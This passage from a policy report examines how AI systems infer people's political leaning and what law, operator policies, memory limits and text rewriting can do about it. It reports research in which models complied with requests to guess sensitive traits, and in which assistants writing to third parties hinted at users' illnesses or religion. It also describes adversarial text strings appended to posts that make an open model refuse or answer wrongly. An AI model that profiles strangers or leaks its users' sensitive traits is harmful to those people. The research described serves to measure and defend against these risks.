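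The proposal instead adds an exception for AI developers who unintentionally end up with sensitive data. Training data collected from the web, for example, will always contain some people's political opinions. A June 2026 draft of the member states' position, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), limits the exception to "incidental and residual" data. Developers would have to try to filter such data out and remove what they later find. If removing the data would require re-engineering the model, they would have to stop it from being used in the model's outputs or disclosed.

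The draft's explanatory text also states that the exception doesn't cover sensitive data given to an AI system while the system is in use. If that wording is kept, an operator can't rely on the exception to store what users tell its assistant about politics.

EU member states agreed on their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds safeguards for using sensitive data in AI training. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The position would let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, but people would have the right to object.

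None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament hasn't agreed on a position. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a June draft by two committees that largely preserves people's existing GDPR rights. Rudl expected a position in February, but the business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv reports in *Digital Omnibus* that divisions within the largest group, the centre-right EPP, have paused the talks.

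In September 2026 the campaign group noyb, which Schrems founded, published what it described as German proposals to restrict the right to have AI companies correct false data. The proposals matter particularly to people with a wrong political label. noyb's *KI* calls the wider plan a "digital expropriation" of Europeans.

### The United States

About twenty American states had comprehensive privacy laws in force at the start of 2026, and none of those laws listed political opinions as sensitive. They typically list religious beliefs, health, sexual orientation and immigration status. This table shows how some laws treat inferences and public posts.

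| State | Is political opinion sensitive? | Inferences | Public posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Not listed, though "philosophical beliefs" are | Personal information if used to build a profile | Mostly excluded |
| Colorado | Not listed | Need consent if they indicate a listed sensitive trait | Mostly excluded |
| Virginia | Not listed | No separate rule; data "revealing" a listed trait need consent | Mostly excluded |

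California gives inferences the clearest protection. Its attorney general concluded in 2022 that a business must tell consumers on request what it has inferred about them, even from public information. A Californian can therefore ask a large company whether it has labelled them a Republican, and ask it to correct or delete the label. Since August 2026, data brokers have also had to act on deletion requests that Californians submit through a single state website. But the state's main privacy law applies only to for-profit businesses above a certain size or volume of data, so it doesn't cover a candidate's campaign.

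The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has used this power against political inferences at least once. In December 2024 it accused the data broker Gravy Analytics of selling sensitive characteristics derived from people's locations, including their political activities. People hadn't chosen to publish this phone location data, so the case is of little help in predicting how the FTC would treat inferences from public posts.

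The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as free speech, with some exceptions, including one for law enforcement. But the Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it doesn't cover the foreign students whose social media accounts the State Department reviewed.

Federal law also doesn't generally stop a private employer from rejecting applicants because of their politics, though California, Washington, D.C., and some other places prohibit it. A state law that went further and banned political profiling based on public posts would probably face a constitutional challenge. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and marketing use of doctors' prescription records because the law violated freedom of speech.

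### A campaign that profiles public posts

Suppose a party in an EU country collects public posts by 10,000 named residents and has a language model label each person left, right or unclear. The party is processing special category data by the time the model outputs a political label, if not earlier. It can use what people have openly declared, such as "proud socialist" in a public profile, if it also has a basis under Article 6. For everyone else, unless a national law gives it a public-interest ground, it would have to argue that people made their politics public by posting about other things, which is a weak argument. The safe course is to get explicit consent first, but that removes most of the reason to infer people's politics.

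The party would normally also have to tell the residents within a month that it holds their data. Any resident could then object to the party using their data for direct marketing, and the party would have to stop doing so. If it used the labels to target advertisements online, it would break the political advertising regulation as well.

National rules can change what is allowed. Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, lets registered political parties process people's political opinions without consent when necessary for the parties' political activities. They can't do so if it is likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and they must stop processing a person's opinions if that person asks them to in writing.

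The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, has enforced these principles against the European Commission. In 2023 the Commission advertised a proposed law on child abuse material to Dutch users of X and excluded people whose interests included certain parties and politicians. The Supervisor found in December 2024 that this was unlawful processing of political opinions and issued a reprimand. The Commission had chosen keywords and left the matching to X, so a campaign that leaves the guess to a platform or an AI company may still be responsible for it.

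A campaign in Ohio could do the same with few legal obstacles. The state has no comprehensive privacy law, and no federal law requires the campaign to get consent or tell anyone. Collecting the posts automatically might breach the platform's terms of use, but that would be a dispute between the campaign and the platform.

### An assistant that stores "user is conservative"

In the EU, an operator that saves a user's political leaning to their account needs an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR, whether the user stated the leaning or the model inferred it. Mentioning it in a private chat doesn't make it public, so in practice the operator needs explicit consent. A user who types "remember that I'm conservative" comes close to giving it if they know what the operator will do with the information. Turning on a general memory setting is much weaker evidence of consent, particularly for a conclusion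 the user never expected the assistant to draw.

The operator's position is less clear if the assistant saves only that the user drives a truck, attends church and is short of money. The entry about church already reveals a religious belief, so it needs its own exception. Whether the three entries together reveal a political opinion depends on how certain a deduction has to be, which the Court hasn't decided. It is also unsettled whether Article 9 applies when a model briefly represents a user's leaning internally without writing it down. The Court's view that the company's intention doesn't matter suggests that Article 9 could apply, but a regulator would first have to show that the model made the inference.

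A user can ask the operator for a copy of their data, as the participants in Dash and colleagues' study did, and have a wrong label corrected. Deletion protects privacy better than correction, because a user can demand that the operator delete unlawfully stored data without revealing how they really vote.

In California, an inference such as "user is conservative" is personal information if the assistant made it to build a profile. The user can see, correct or delete it, but the operator doesn't need consent to create it. Most other states with comprehensive privacy laws give users similar rights to access and delete their data, but it is less certain that these rights cover inferences. Federal law would matter mainly if the operator promised not to store political views and did so anyway, since the FTC can treat a broken privacy promise as deception.

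## What can the operators of assistants do, and does it work?

Operators can restrict what customers do with their models, what their assistants remember about users, and what the assistants write to other people, but none of these measures reliably prevents political inference. Usage rules and refusals are meant to stop outsiders from guessing a stranger's politics, but models have mostly complied when researchers asked for such guesses. Limits on memory restrain the operator itself, and they rest largely on promises that are hard to check from outside. The best-tested measure is instructing the assistant to protect the user's privacy when it writes to third parties. With this instruction, three of five recent models almost never stated sensitive traits openly, but another model could still infer the trait from what they wrote in 16% to 25% of cases.

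| Measure | Whom it restrains | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage rules | Customers of a hosted model | Can rule out research | Some banned accounts, no measured effect on political guesses |
| Refusal | Anyone who asks a hosted model for a guess | Blocks research and moderation too | Models complied in most published experiments |
| Limits on memory and advertising | The operator | Less helpful answers, less advertising income | Sensitive details still get into memory |
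| Same answers for users of every party | The operator | Less relevant answers | One audit found a small shift |
| Limits on agents' messages | The assistant, when it writes to others | Fewer needs met without asking | Large drop in open disclosure, smaller drop in hints |

### Usage rules

The four largest American providers have quite different rules, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are the strictest. They prohibit "classification of individuals based on their social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data", and give "inferring sensitive attributes" as an example. OpenAI doesn't define a sensitive attribute, but it repeats the ban in its *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, so it probably means to include political leaning. Campaigns also may not use its services to decide which voter should receive which message, but they may use them to analyse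 data for planning or to spot trends. A party could therefore have ChatGPT summarise what 10,000 posts say about rents, but not label each poster as left or right.

Taken literally, OpenAI's ban also covers much of the research in this field, including the study in which Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o guess Reddit users' party affiliation. OpenAI can grant exceptions to specific partners case by case, but this probably helps large institutes more than graduate students.

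Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, mentions inferring political opinions only in a ban on sorting people by biometric data, though other clauses may cover inference from text. Customers may not track people's online activities without consent, even by analysing data collected earlier, or compile dossiers on them to harass or surveil them. Content moderation, journalism and analysis of aggregated or anonymised data are exempt unless they serve one of the banned purposes. An older Anthropic help page, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, goes further and tells customers not to have agents build profiles of people based on sensitive characteristics.

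Anthropic has also dropped a rule that dealt directly with campaigns. In 2025 it described voter and campaign targeting as something it specifically prohibited. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the new policy omits the old ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". The change took effect nine days after the midterm elections. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, but this one looks like a loosening. A campaign that wants to pick recipients by their guessed politics now faces an explicit ban at OpenAI but only the general clauses on tracking and profiles at Anthropic.

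An employer might use a model to avoid hiring Democrats. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review any AI recommendation on whom to hire, and requires the employer to tell applicants that it used AI. Anthropic's ban on discrimination lists race, religion, disability and five other attributes, but not politics. The disclosure might still help applicants, but they wouldn't learn from it that the model had guessed how they vote.

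Google has a more general rule that prohibits using other people's personal data without legally required consent, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. For political labels, this rule adds a contractual ban to the legal one in the EU, but it adds almost nothing in Ohio, where the law requires no consent. Google can allow exceptions for educational or scientific purposes, or where the public benefit is large.

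The newsletter Somantix Ledger reports that Meta added six prohibitions copied from the EU's AI Act to its worldwide AI terms (*Vol26, Issue 12 Smaller Changes*) and removed them not long afterwards (*Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms*). One of them banned classifying people by behaviour or traits in ways that lead to unfavourable treatment. The Act still applies in Europe. For developers who build on Meta's models, ConductAtlas lists a separate rule against using platform data to target people by their political beliefs.

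Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer is subject only to the law and the model's licence terms, such as Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, and not to any of these hosted services' rules.

Even on a hosted service, the operator has to notice a violation before it can act. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* page describes using both automated systems and human reviewers. Anthropic used to act when it learned of a violation and now acts when it suspects one, which should catch more abuse but also more innocent customers. OpenAI has banned users who seemed linked to the Chinese government and were researching its critics. One asked ChatGPT who funded an X account that criticised the government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT answered both with publicly available information before OpenAI banned the users.

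A political guess is harder to spot than either of those requests because it can look ordinary, as when someone pastes in a colleague's posts and asks what the writer probably thinks about taxes. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations from a single week (one in 50,000) broke the company's election rules. This suggests that election abuse by ordinary users is rare, but the figure doesn't include guesses about a stranger's politics that had nothing to do with an election. A campaign processing thousands of voters would also be more likely to connect its own software to Claude than to use the chat app.

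### Refusal

A model that declines to guess a person's politics would stop users who aren't deterred by a usage policy's threat of a ban. The published experiments suggest that models seldom decline. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o to infer a party from texts, it gave a usable answer for more than 96% of them. Other researchers got models to guess political leaning from usernames alone.

These were older models, but *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence. It tests what assistants reveal in messages to third parties, using another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, to guess what a recipient could infer. The prompt told the model that it was "an adversarial inference agent" whose job was to infer private attributes of whoever wrote a message. The model complied often enough to identify people's illnesses, religion and money troubles in a large share of cases, even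 though OpenAI's usage policy prohibits customers from inferring sensitive attributes. Politics was not among the traits tested, and a model might be more careful with it.

The models in Jain and colleagues' study declined to infer politics more often than personality, but perhaps only for lack of evidence. Refusing to guess looks the same from the outside as being unable to. A researcher could separate the two by asking about posts in which people state their party outright, since a model that still declined would be refusing.

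The existing experiments probably make models look more compliant than they are. Researchers who want political labels adjust their instructions until the model provides them, and a team whose model kept refusing would have had no results to publish. Most of the experiments also access models through developer interfaces (APIs), where an operator may apply fewer safeguards than in its chat app. The subject gets little attention. Mireshghallah and Li classified 1,322 papers on AI privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and found that attribute inference, leaks by agents and the compiling of public information together accounted for less than 8% of them.

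A proper test of refusal would need legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, because a model that refused everything would do perfectly on the harmful requests but be useless. Anthropic tests its election safeguards this way, with 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as help with campaign material. A test for political guesses could put the same post in two requests, one from a sociologist who wants 5,000 anonymised posts labelled for a study of polarisation and one from a manager who wants to know how a job applicant votes.

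The model can tell these requests apart only by what the asker chooses to mention, and the manager can claim to be a sociologist or give no reason. Refusing only requests that contain a name would stop a model with web access from looking someone up, but it wouldn't help much otherwise, because a manager who pastes in an applicant's posts already knows who wrote them and can delete the name. Most researchers send anonymous text, so a model that refused to label it would mainly obstruct them. Moderators also have a legitimate need for political labels, for example to find networks of fake accounts that pose as voters of both parties.

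Refusal therefore seems most useful where the purpose is obvious or the scale is large, such as a request for a list of local opponents or for the party of each person on a long list of names. It won't stop a curious neighbour with a single question, who can rephrase it. But language models changed political profiling mainly by removing small obstacles, so even having to rephrase may deter some people.

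### Limits on memory

Usage policies restrict an operator's customers but not the operator itself, which holds the longest records of what its users write. How it uses those records depends on the law and on its own privacy promises.

The simplest promise an operator can make is not to store political inferences. OpenAI made a similar promise about sensitive details, but some still appeared in the memories that Dash and colleagues studied. A filter could probably catch an entry like "user is conservative", but not separate entries about a truck, a church and a tight budget, which could together suggest the same leaning. Blocking those too would leave little in memory, and users turn memory on because they want the assistant to remember such things.

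ConductAtlas quotes another promise from OpenAI's privacy policy, that the company doesn't process sensitive personal data "for the purposes of inferring characteristics about a consumer". This is narrower than a ban on political inference. It covers inferences drawn from sensitive data, such as guessing someone's income from their illness, but doesn't mention sensitive conclusions drawn from ordinary data, such as guessing someone's party from a repair bill. The phrase comes from California's privacy law, which doesn't list political opinions as sensitive.

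Showing users what the assistant has stored about them lets them correct false entries or delete true ones. This works for written statements, but if a model infers a user's politics by combining several harmless entries only when it writes an answer, there is no political entry to show. An operator could have the model generate and display its best guess, but that would create a label the user may not want the assistant to hold.

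Deletion has a different weakness, which is that the data often outlasts the user's request. Mireshghallah and Li compiled the companies' stated practice as of September 2025:

| Company | How long it kept chats | What could remain after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 days for users who opted out of training, five years for others | Chats flagged by safety filters for up to two years, chats sent with feedback for up to ten |
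| OpenAI | Up to 30 days even for "temporary" chats | Chats needed for legal or security reasons |
| Google | 18 months by default | Chats read by human reviewers, for up to three years |
| xAI | No fixed period given | Anything already used to train a model |

Clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down counted as feedback, so a user could trigger the longest retention period without realising it. For part of 2025, a federal court order in a copyright case also required OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. Companies often revise their retention periods, so the numbers may be out of date.

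Deleting a memory may stop the assistant from adapting to a person's politics while leaving the operator able to infer them. Mireshghallah and Li's conclusion that deletion exists on paper and not in practice therefore seems too strong here. A chat kept in a safety archive for two years can leak or end up in court, but the assistant needn't use it to answer a question about tariffs. Deletion is thus more useful to someone worried about slanted answers than to someone worried about a hostile government.

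Advertising gives an operator the strongest reason to use what it can infer. Since 16 December 2025, Instagram's privacy policy has let Meta use people's conversations with its assistant to personalise content and advertisements (Naidu, 2025). Meta excludes conversations about politics. But The Washington Times (2026) points out that an interest in renewable energy doesn't count as politics, so Meta could use a chat about solar panels to target political content.

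Meta's exclusion works by topic, so it leaves in place the weaker clues that let GPT-4o guess Reddit users' party from non-political comments. A company could exclude those clues too by keeping chats out of its advertising systems entirely and choosing advertisements by the current question alone. A person who asks about campsites would then see an advertisement for tents, and the company would give up the income from knowing more about that person. This policy would also be easier to audit, because an inspector could check whether any chat data reaches the advertising system without deciding which chats are political.

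### Answers that don't depend on the user's party

An operator could let its assistant remember everything and still require it to give every user the same political answers. Timoneda's scripted conversations suggest this can work on at least some topics, such as climate change.

Answers need not be identical for every user. A farmer who asks about tariffs is better served by an answer about soybeans than by a general one. A sensible standard would let the examples vary but not the facts included about each candidate, the objections raised or the overall slant. Deciding whether an answer meets that standard takes judgement, and the judge may be biased, but if the same judge rates answers with memory on and off, a constant bias cancels out when the two sets of ratings are compared.

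The Princeton audit of ChatGPT worked like this and found a shift of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. Effects of that size are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a shift of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, a simple comparison needs about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

independent answers in each condition. For $d=0.10$ that is almost 1,570 answers with memory on and as many with it off. A shift of half a standard deviation would take only 63. Comparing each person's answers with their own, as the Princeton team did, can reduce the number, but someone who asks ChatGPT the same question a few times with memory on and off will learn nothing about a shift this small.

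The audit also has to run in real user accounts. The Center for Information Technology Policy notes that auditors usually query models through the developer interface, which lacks the personalisation that ordinary users get. An assistant could pass a test of political balance this way and still give Democrats and Republicans different answers.

Operators could run these audits far more cheaply than outsiders, since they already have the accounts. But to test whether users' politics make a difference, they would have to ask users about their politics, which would create a store of sensitive data. Outside researchers can avoid this by asking volunteers directly, as the Princeton team did. An operator could also plant political hints in the memory of invented accounts, which would harm nobody's privacy but would be less informative about real users.

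If an audit finds a shift, the operator could turn memory off for questions about elections. The assistant would then know about the farmer's farm only if the farmer mentioned it. The person's name and location could still be clues, and the Center cites research in which personalisation affected answers that didn't mention the personalisation. Location is hard to withhold, since an assistant can't explain a Senate race without knowing the state.

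### What agents reveal to other people

Assistants now also write to third parties on a user's behalf, to book a hotel or reply to a colleague, and the recipient may learn something the user never chose to share. In Huang and colleagues' example, an assistant with information about its user's diabetes asks a travel coordinator for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The assistant never mentions diabetes, but the coordinator could infer it from these requests.

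*InferPriv* measures how often this happens. The team created ten fictional users, each with 27 everyday memories, and added three records that pointed to one of ten sensitive traits: six health conditions, two religions (Judaism and Islam) and two financial problems. Five models each answered ten routine messages about travel, meals or scheduling. Leaving out implausible combinations, such as pregnant men, there were 950 cases. The team tested each model first with an instruction to personalise the reply, then with an added instruction not to overshare sensitive information.

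The guesser saw the reply but not the memories, and could name up to three traits. It might sometimes name the right one by luck, so Huang and colleagues subtracted its success on replies written without the three sensitive records. They also sampled five replies per case and counted a leak if any of them gave the trait away:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i\le5}g(y_i)-\max_{i\le5}g(y_i^{\varnothing})\right]$$

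Here $y_i$ is a reply written with the sensitive records, $y_i^{\varnothing}$ is one written without them, and $g$ is 1 if the guesser names the trait and 0 if not. The scores exclude the few cases where the task required the assistant to act on the sensitive records.

| Model | Stated openly, ordinary instruction | Stated openly, privacy instruction | Inferred, ordinary instruction | Inferred, privacy instruction |
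|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 10.3% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 5.1% | 0.9% | 26.1% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 3.7% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 2.9% | 55.7% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 55.2% | 14.7% | 61.3% | 37.4% |

The privacy instruction helped every model. With it, the first three almost never named the trait, but the instruction was much less effective at stopping them from hinting at the trait. A test that searched replies only for the trait's name would have missed those hints and scored the three models as almost perfect. Having GPT-6.1 Sol reason for longer before replying made no clear difference.

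The figures are for a bad case. Allowing only one guess per reply lowers the range for the first three models from 16–25% to 13–21%. The rates are also higher because they count the worst of five replies. If each reply leaked independently, a 25% rate over five replies would mean about 6% for a single reply. But an assistant that sends messages every day has many more than five chances to leak.

The instruction seemed to make replies only slightly less helpful. The share of replies that met all the user's stated needs fell by no more than 2.3 percentage points for any model. But this measure counts only needs that the memories state explicitly and that the task requires, so it misses a user with diabetes who no longer gets a fridge because the assistant has become discreet. Huang and colleagues suggest that the assistant could ask whether the room has a fridge without mentioning medicine.

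Politics was not among the traits, and assistants could well leak it less often. The team chose traits that affect everyday behaviour, such as what people eat and spend, and political leaning affects these choices less. An assistant would more often reveal it through a person's calendar, for example by telling a colleague that the person can't meet on Saturday because they are door-knocking for a campaign. Religion is also a clue to politics, so an assistant that asks for a kosher meal or a seat on the early train back for church also gives some evidence of the person's politics.

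Most of the sensitive records named the trait, so Huang and colleagues also tested versions with the name removed, such as a tax record that listed insulin and glucose monitors but not diabetes. When GPT-6.1 Sol was given the privacy instruction, the guesser's first guess identified the trait from its replies 20.6% of the time with the name removed, compared with 21.0% with the original records. Removing the name made little difference because the model used the other details. If an operator deleted "user is conservative" from an assistant's memory but kept the evidence for it, the effect would probably be similarly small.

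Huang and colleagues propose two stronger remedies but didn't test either. A filter could withhold every memory that the task doesn't need, so that an assistant booking a restaurant never receives the tax record. Or a second model could check each outgoing message for clues and rewrite it. The filter looks more dependable because the assistant can't leak clues from memories it never received, but the filter has to predict which memories will matter before the reply is written. For messages that remain risky, they want the assistant to warn the user and ask permission before sending. These requests would have to be rare enough that users keep reading them, and an agent that asked about every dinner reservation would no longer save users time.

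## Can people hide their leaning by rewriting what they post?

Rewriting a post can make its author's political leaning harder to guess, but it also removes part of what the author wanted to say and doesn't affect earlier posts. When people tried to hide a personal trait by rewriting short texts themselves, they succeeded 28% of the time. Language models do better, and their rewrites have cut the accuracy of guesses about traits such as age and location by about half. However, the main tests didn't cover political leaning.

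### Why deleting names and places isn't enough

Standard anonymisation software searches a text for names, addresses, dates and similar details and masks them. It would find almost nothing to mask in the post about the truck and the camping trip. It might mask the $900, but it would leave "truck" and "church" because they are ordinary words. Masking has the same limitation with assistants' messages to third parties, which can hint at a trait without naming it.

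*Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) gives the example "even vending machines are built into apartment walls here". Microsoft's masking tool, Azure, left it unchanged, and the text was still revealing after other methods rewrote it several times. A paraphrasing program called Dipper replaced the vending machines with jars in the text.

Writing style can also contain cues. Adelani, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing Author Profiling through Zero-Shot Multilingual Back-Translation*, tried to remove them by translating texts into another language and back. "Thank u papi" came back from Chinese as "Thank you dad", without the word that suggested a Latino writer. On one dataset, this lowered a classifier's F1 score for race from 0.89 to 0.67. The team tested only race and gender, but *How to keep text private?* (2022) describes a similar method,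 using French, that also aimed to hide political leaning. But a good translation keeps the content, and *Style Transfer Through Back-Translation* (2018) notes that the topic and sentiment of political comments reveal the commenter's side.

### How well people do it themselves

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can spot and remove revealing cues. They gave each of 240 American adults four synthetic online comments. A language model could infer one of eight traits from each comment. The traits included the writer's age, occupation and income, but not their politics.

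Participants first rated how likely a model was to infer each trait. They identified the right trait 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%).

The researchers then told participants the trait and asked them to hide it without changing the comment's meaning. The model could no longer infer the trait from 28% of the participants' rewrites, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's rewrites when it was given the same information. Rescriber, a tool that detects and replaces personal details, hid the trait in 24% of comments when it used placeholders and 12% when it used more general wording, counting only the comments in which it found something to replace.

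| Strategy | Share of participants' rewrites | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 60% | 37% |
| Deleting words | 33% | 63% |
| Using more general terms | 19% | 67% |
| Adding ambiguity | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 10% | 58% |

These figures come from 124 rewrites, some of which combined strategies. Wang and colleagues chose similar numbers of successes and failures, so the rates are useful for comparing strategies but overstate how often each one works.

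Paraphrasing often failed because it left the cue in place. One participant reworded a comment about driving people around but kept a mention of giving them rides, and the model still inferred that the commenter was a taxi driver. ChatGPT also struggled to find every cue. In a comment about the ghost of an executed monarch in Munich's Residenz, it changed the building to "a famous palace", which wasn't vague enough to hide the location. A participant hid it by also changing the monarch to a man and removing the mention of "ornate" halls.

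Participants knew which trait to hide, an advantage people don't normally have when they post. They might have tried harder if the secrets had been their own, though. Political leaning is probably harder to hide than some of the eight traits, because often no single detail reveals it. Replacing "MBA" with "my degree" was enough to hide one writer's education, but the truck post has no similar phrase to replace.

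### How a language model rewrites a post

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, used one language model to find the cues and another to remove them:

1. The first model guesses the trait and explains which parts of the text led to the guess.
2. The second model receives the text and the explanation, and deletes those parts or makes them more general.
3. The first model tries again on the new version, without access to the old one. The cycle repeats until it can no longer infer the trait or reaches a fixed number of rounds.

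If $t_i$ is the text in round $i$ and $A_i$ the guess with its explanation, each round computes

$$A_i=M_{\text{guess}}(t_i),\qquad t_{i+1}=M_{\text{rewrite}}(t_i,A_i)$$

The explanation matters a lot. GPT-4 hid more in two rounds with it than in five rounds without it.

Here is how the truck post might change. The last column is calculated with the same made-up word weights that gave the original a 0.73 probability of being Republican.

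| Version | Text | Probability of Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Took the truck in before church and the mechanic wants $900. Guess we're camping this year instead of flying. | 0.73 |
| After round 1 | Took the car in this morning and the mechanic wants $900. Guess we're camping this year instead of flying. | 0.43 |
| After round 2 | Took the car in this morning and the repair will cost a lot. Guess we're having a cheaper holiday this year. | 0.50 |

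In round 1 the first model picks out "truck" and "church", and the second removes them. The remaining words lean slightly Democratic, so a classifier that must choose a party now labels the author a Democrat. If the author is a Democrat who goes to church, the rewrite has turned a wrong guess into a correct one.

Round 2 removes the other weighted words, so the classifier has nothing left to base a prediction on. Without those words, the author's friends can no longer say whether $900 is too much or recommend a campsite.

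### How much the rewrites hide

Staab and colleagues tested their method on comments from 426 Reddit profiles, covering the same eight traits as *Beyond PII*. GPT-4 inferred the traits correctly 86.7% of the time from the original comments, 66.3% after Azure had masked them, and 41.6% after five rounds of rewriting by GPT-4. In a separate test with 50 people, most raters would have used 93% of the rewritten texts in an online conversation, but only 37% of the masked ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters scored how well the meaning survived at 0.79 after one round of rewriting and 0.67 after three.

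The method hid precise details much better than broad ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 identified the right city 1.3% of the time but the right country 46.1% of the time. Political leaning is more like a person's country than their city, since it has few possible values and many small cues can point to it.

Two methods from 2026 try to choose the edits more carefully. One of them, Yan and colleagues' TRACE, gives the rewriting model a list of the words that most influenced another model's guess and a step-by-step account of the reasoning from text to trait. On real Reddit comments, TRACE reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 78.6% to 30.0%, while Staab and colleagues' method reduced it to 41.4%.

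In one of their examples, a rewrite changed a man's comment about his teenage love of James Bond and Sean Connery into one about "famous movies" and "the classics". The model's guess of his gender changed from male to female, but readers could no longer tell which films he meant.

In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid such losses with a method called IntentAnony. It first identifies the writer's purpose, such as sharing information or expressing an opinion. It then limits how precisely the text may reveal each trait and edits only details that the purpose doesn't require. In a comment about days out in Oslo, it changed Frogner Park to "a local park" and brown cheese to "our favorite cheese", but kept the picnic, the coffee and most of a joke about a laptop.

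| Method | Model making the guess | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking with Azure | GPT-4 | 86.7% | 66.3% | 0.76 |
| Guess-and-rewrite cycle, five rounds | GPT-4 | 86.7% | 41.6% | above 0.76 |
| TRACE, synthetic comments | GPT-4o | 71.2% | 26.7% | 0.87 |
| IntentAnony, Reddit-style texts | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.0% | 35.3% | 0.92 |

Utility measures how well a text keeps its meaning and readability, but the studies calculate it differently, so the last column allows only a rough comparison. Shen and colleagues also ran Staab and colleagues' method on their own texts. On one dataset, it hid about as much as IntentAnony but had a lower utility score (0.79 against 0.92). On the other, it hid more, reducing accuracy to 33.4%, compared with 41.0% for IntentAnony. Shen and colleagues had removed texts without a clear purpose, which probably helped IntentAnony.

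IntentAnony's results varied a lot by trait. On the first dataset, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 33.8% for relationship status but only from 89.0% to 73.2% for gender, and it rose slightly for income, from 73.6% to 74.5%. None of the three studies tested political leaning, so it could turn out like any of these.

### Does polishing a text hide its author's party?

The most direct evidence on politics comes from a study of ordinary editing, where the rewrites weren't meant to hide anything. In *Secret Keepers*, Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues (2024) had three language models correct or rephrase speeches by 710 members of Congress, half from each party. Classifiers trained on original speeches then guessed each speaker's party. Across party and the five other traits studied (age, gender, personality, empathy and morality), the rewrites lowered F1 scores by an average of about six points, but scores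 stayed above chance. When a rewrite made a correct party guess wrong, it was more often a Republican mistaken for a Democrat than the reverse.

Asking ChatGPT to fix a post's grammar is therefore unlikely to hide the author's party, at least if the post is as political as a speech in Congress. A follow-up, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), found that such editing reduced the variation in writing complexity between texts by 21% to 50% but largely kept their content. Editing can therefore make a Republican and a Democrat sound more alike while they still argue for different things.

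Even the six-point drop may overstate the protection, because the classifiers were trained only on unedited texts. Someone who expected edited texts could train a classifier on those instead.

### What rewriting can't hide

Rewriting a political post can't hide the writer's opinion without removing the point of the post, such as that the minimum wage should be higher. IntentAnony would probably leave the opinion in, since it lists political views among the things a writer may want to disclose. Not posting about politics helps, but GPT-4o still guessed Reddit users' party better than chance after Lee and colleagues had filtered out political posts.

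Weak cues also add up. Suppose each of a person's posts is $r$ times as likely to come from a Republican as from a Democrat. If the parties are equally common and the posts are independent, the odds that the person is a Republican after $n$ posts are

$$\text{odds}=r^n$$

With $r=1.5$, a single post gives a 60% probability. If rewriting reduces $r$ to 1.1, one post gives only 52%, but 20 posts give 87%. Real posts repeat the same cues, so the probability would rise more slowly. *Secret Keepers* provides some evidence of this cumulative effect for empathy. Rewriting was less effective against classifiers that used all of a person's essays together than against those that used each essay separately. Hiding a leaning may therefore require checking the whole posting history rather than one post at a time.

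People can edit or delete their old posts, but much of that history may remain in copies they don't control. The comments that Staab and colleagues used were already in several large public collections of Reddit data.

A rewrite that works against one model can fail against a stronger one. On Yan and colleagues' synthetic comments, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both right about 68% of the time before rewriting. After TRACE used GPT-3.5 to rewrite the comments, GPT-3.5 was right 26.9% of the time and the stronger Gemini 33.9%. The rewrites still helped against Gemini, but a post can stay online for years while models improve. Staab and colleagues say their method can't guarantee anonymity against a more capable model or someone with background knowledge.

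Yan and colleagues' second defence depends even more on the model. It leaves the post's wording alone and adds a string of text at the end that makes a model refuse to guess. A program finds the string by trial and error, using the probabilities the model assigns to its next words, so the model has to be open. The string cut the accuracy of a small Llama 3.1 model from 57.1% to zero, but when the researchers had GPT-4o remove suspicious text first, accuracy rose to 33.9%. For a model that wouldn't refuse, they used a string that steered it to a wrong answer. With politics, a wrong answer could label the poster as a supporter of the other party, which could be just as harmful.

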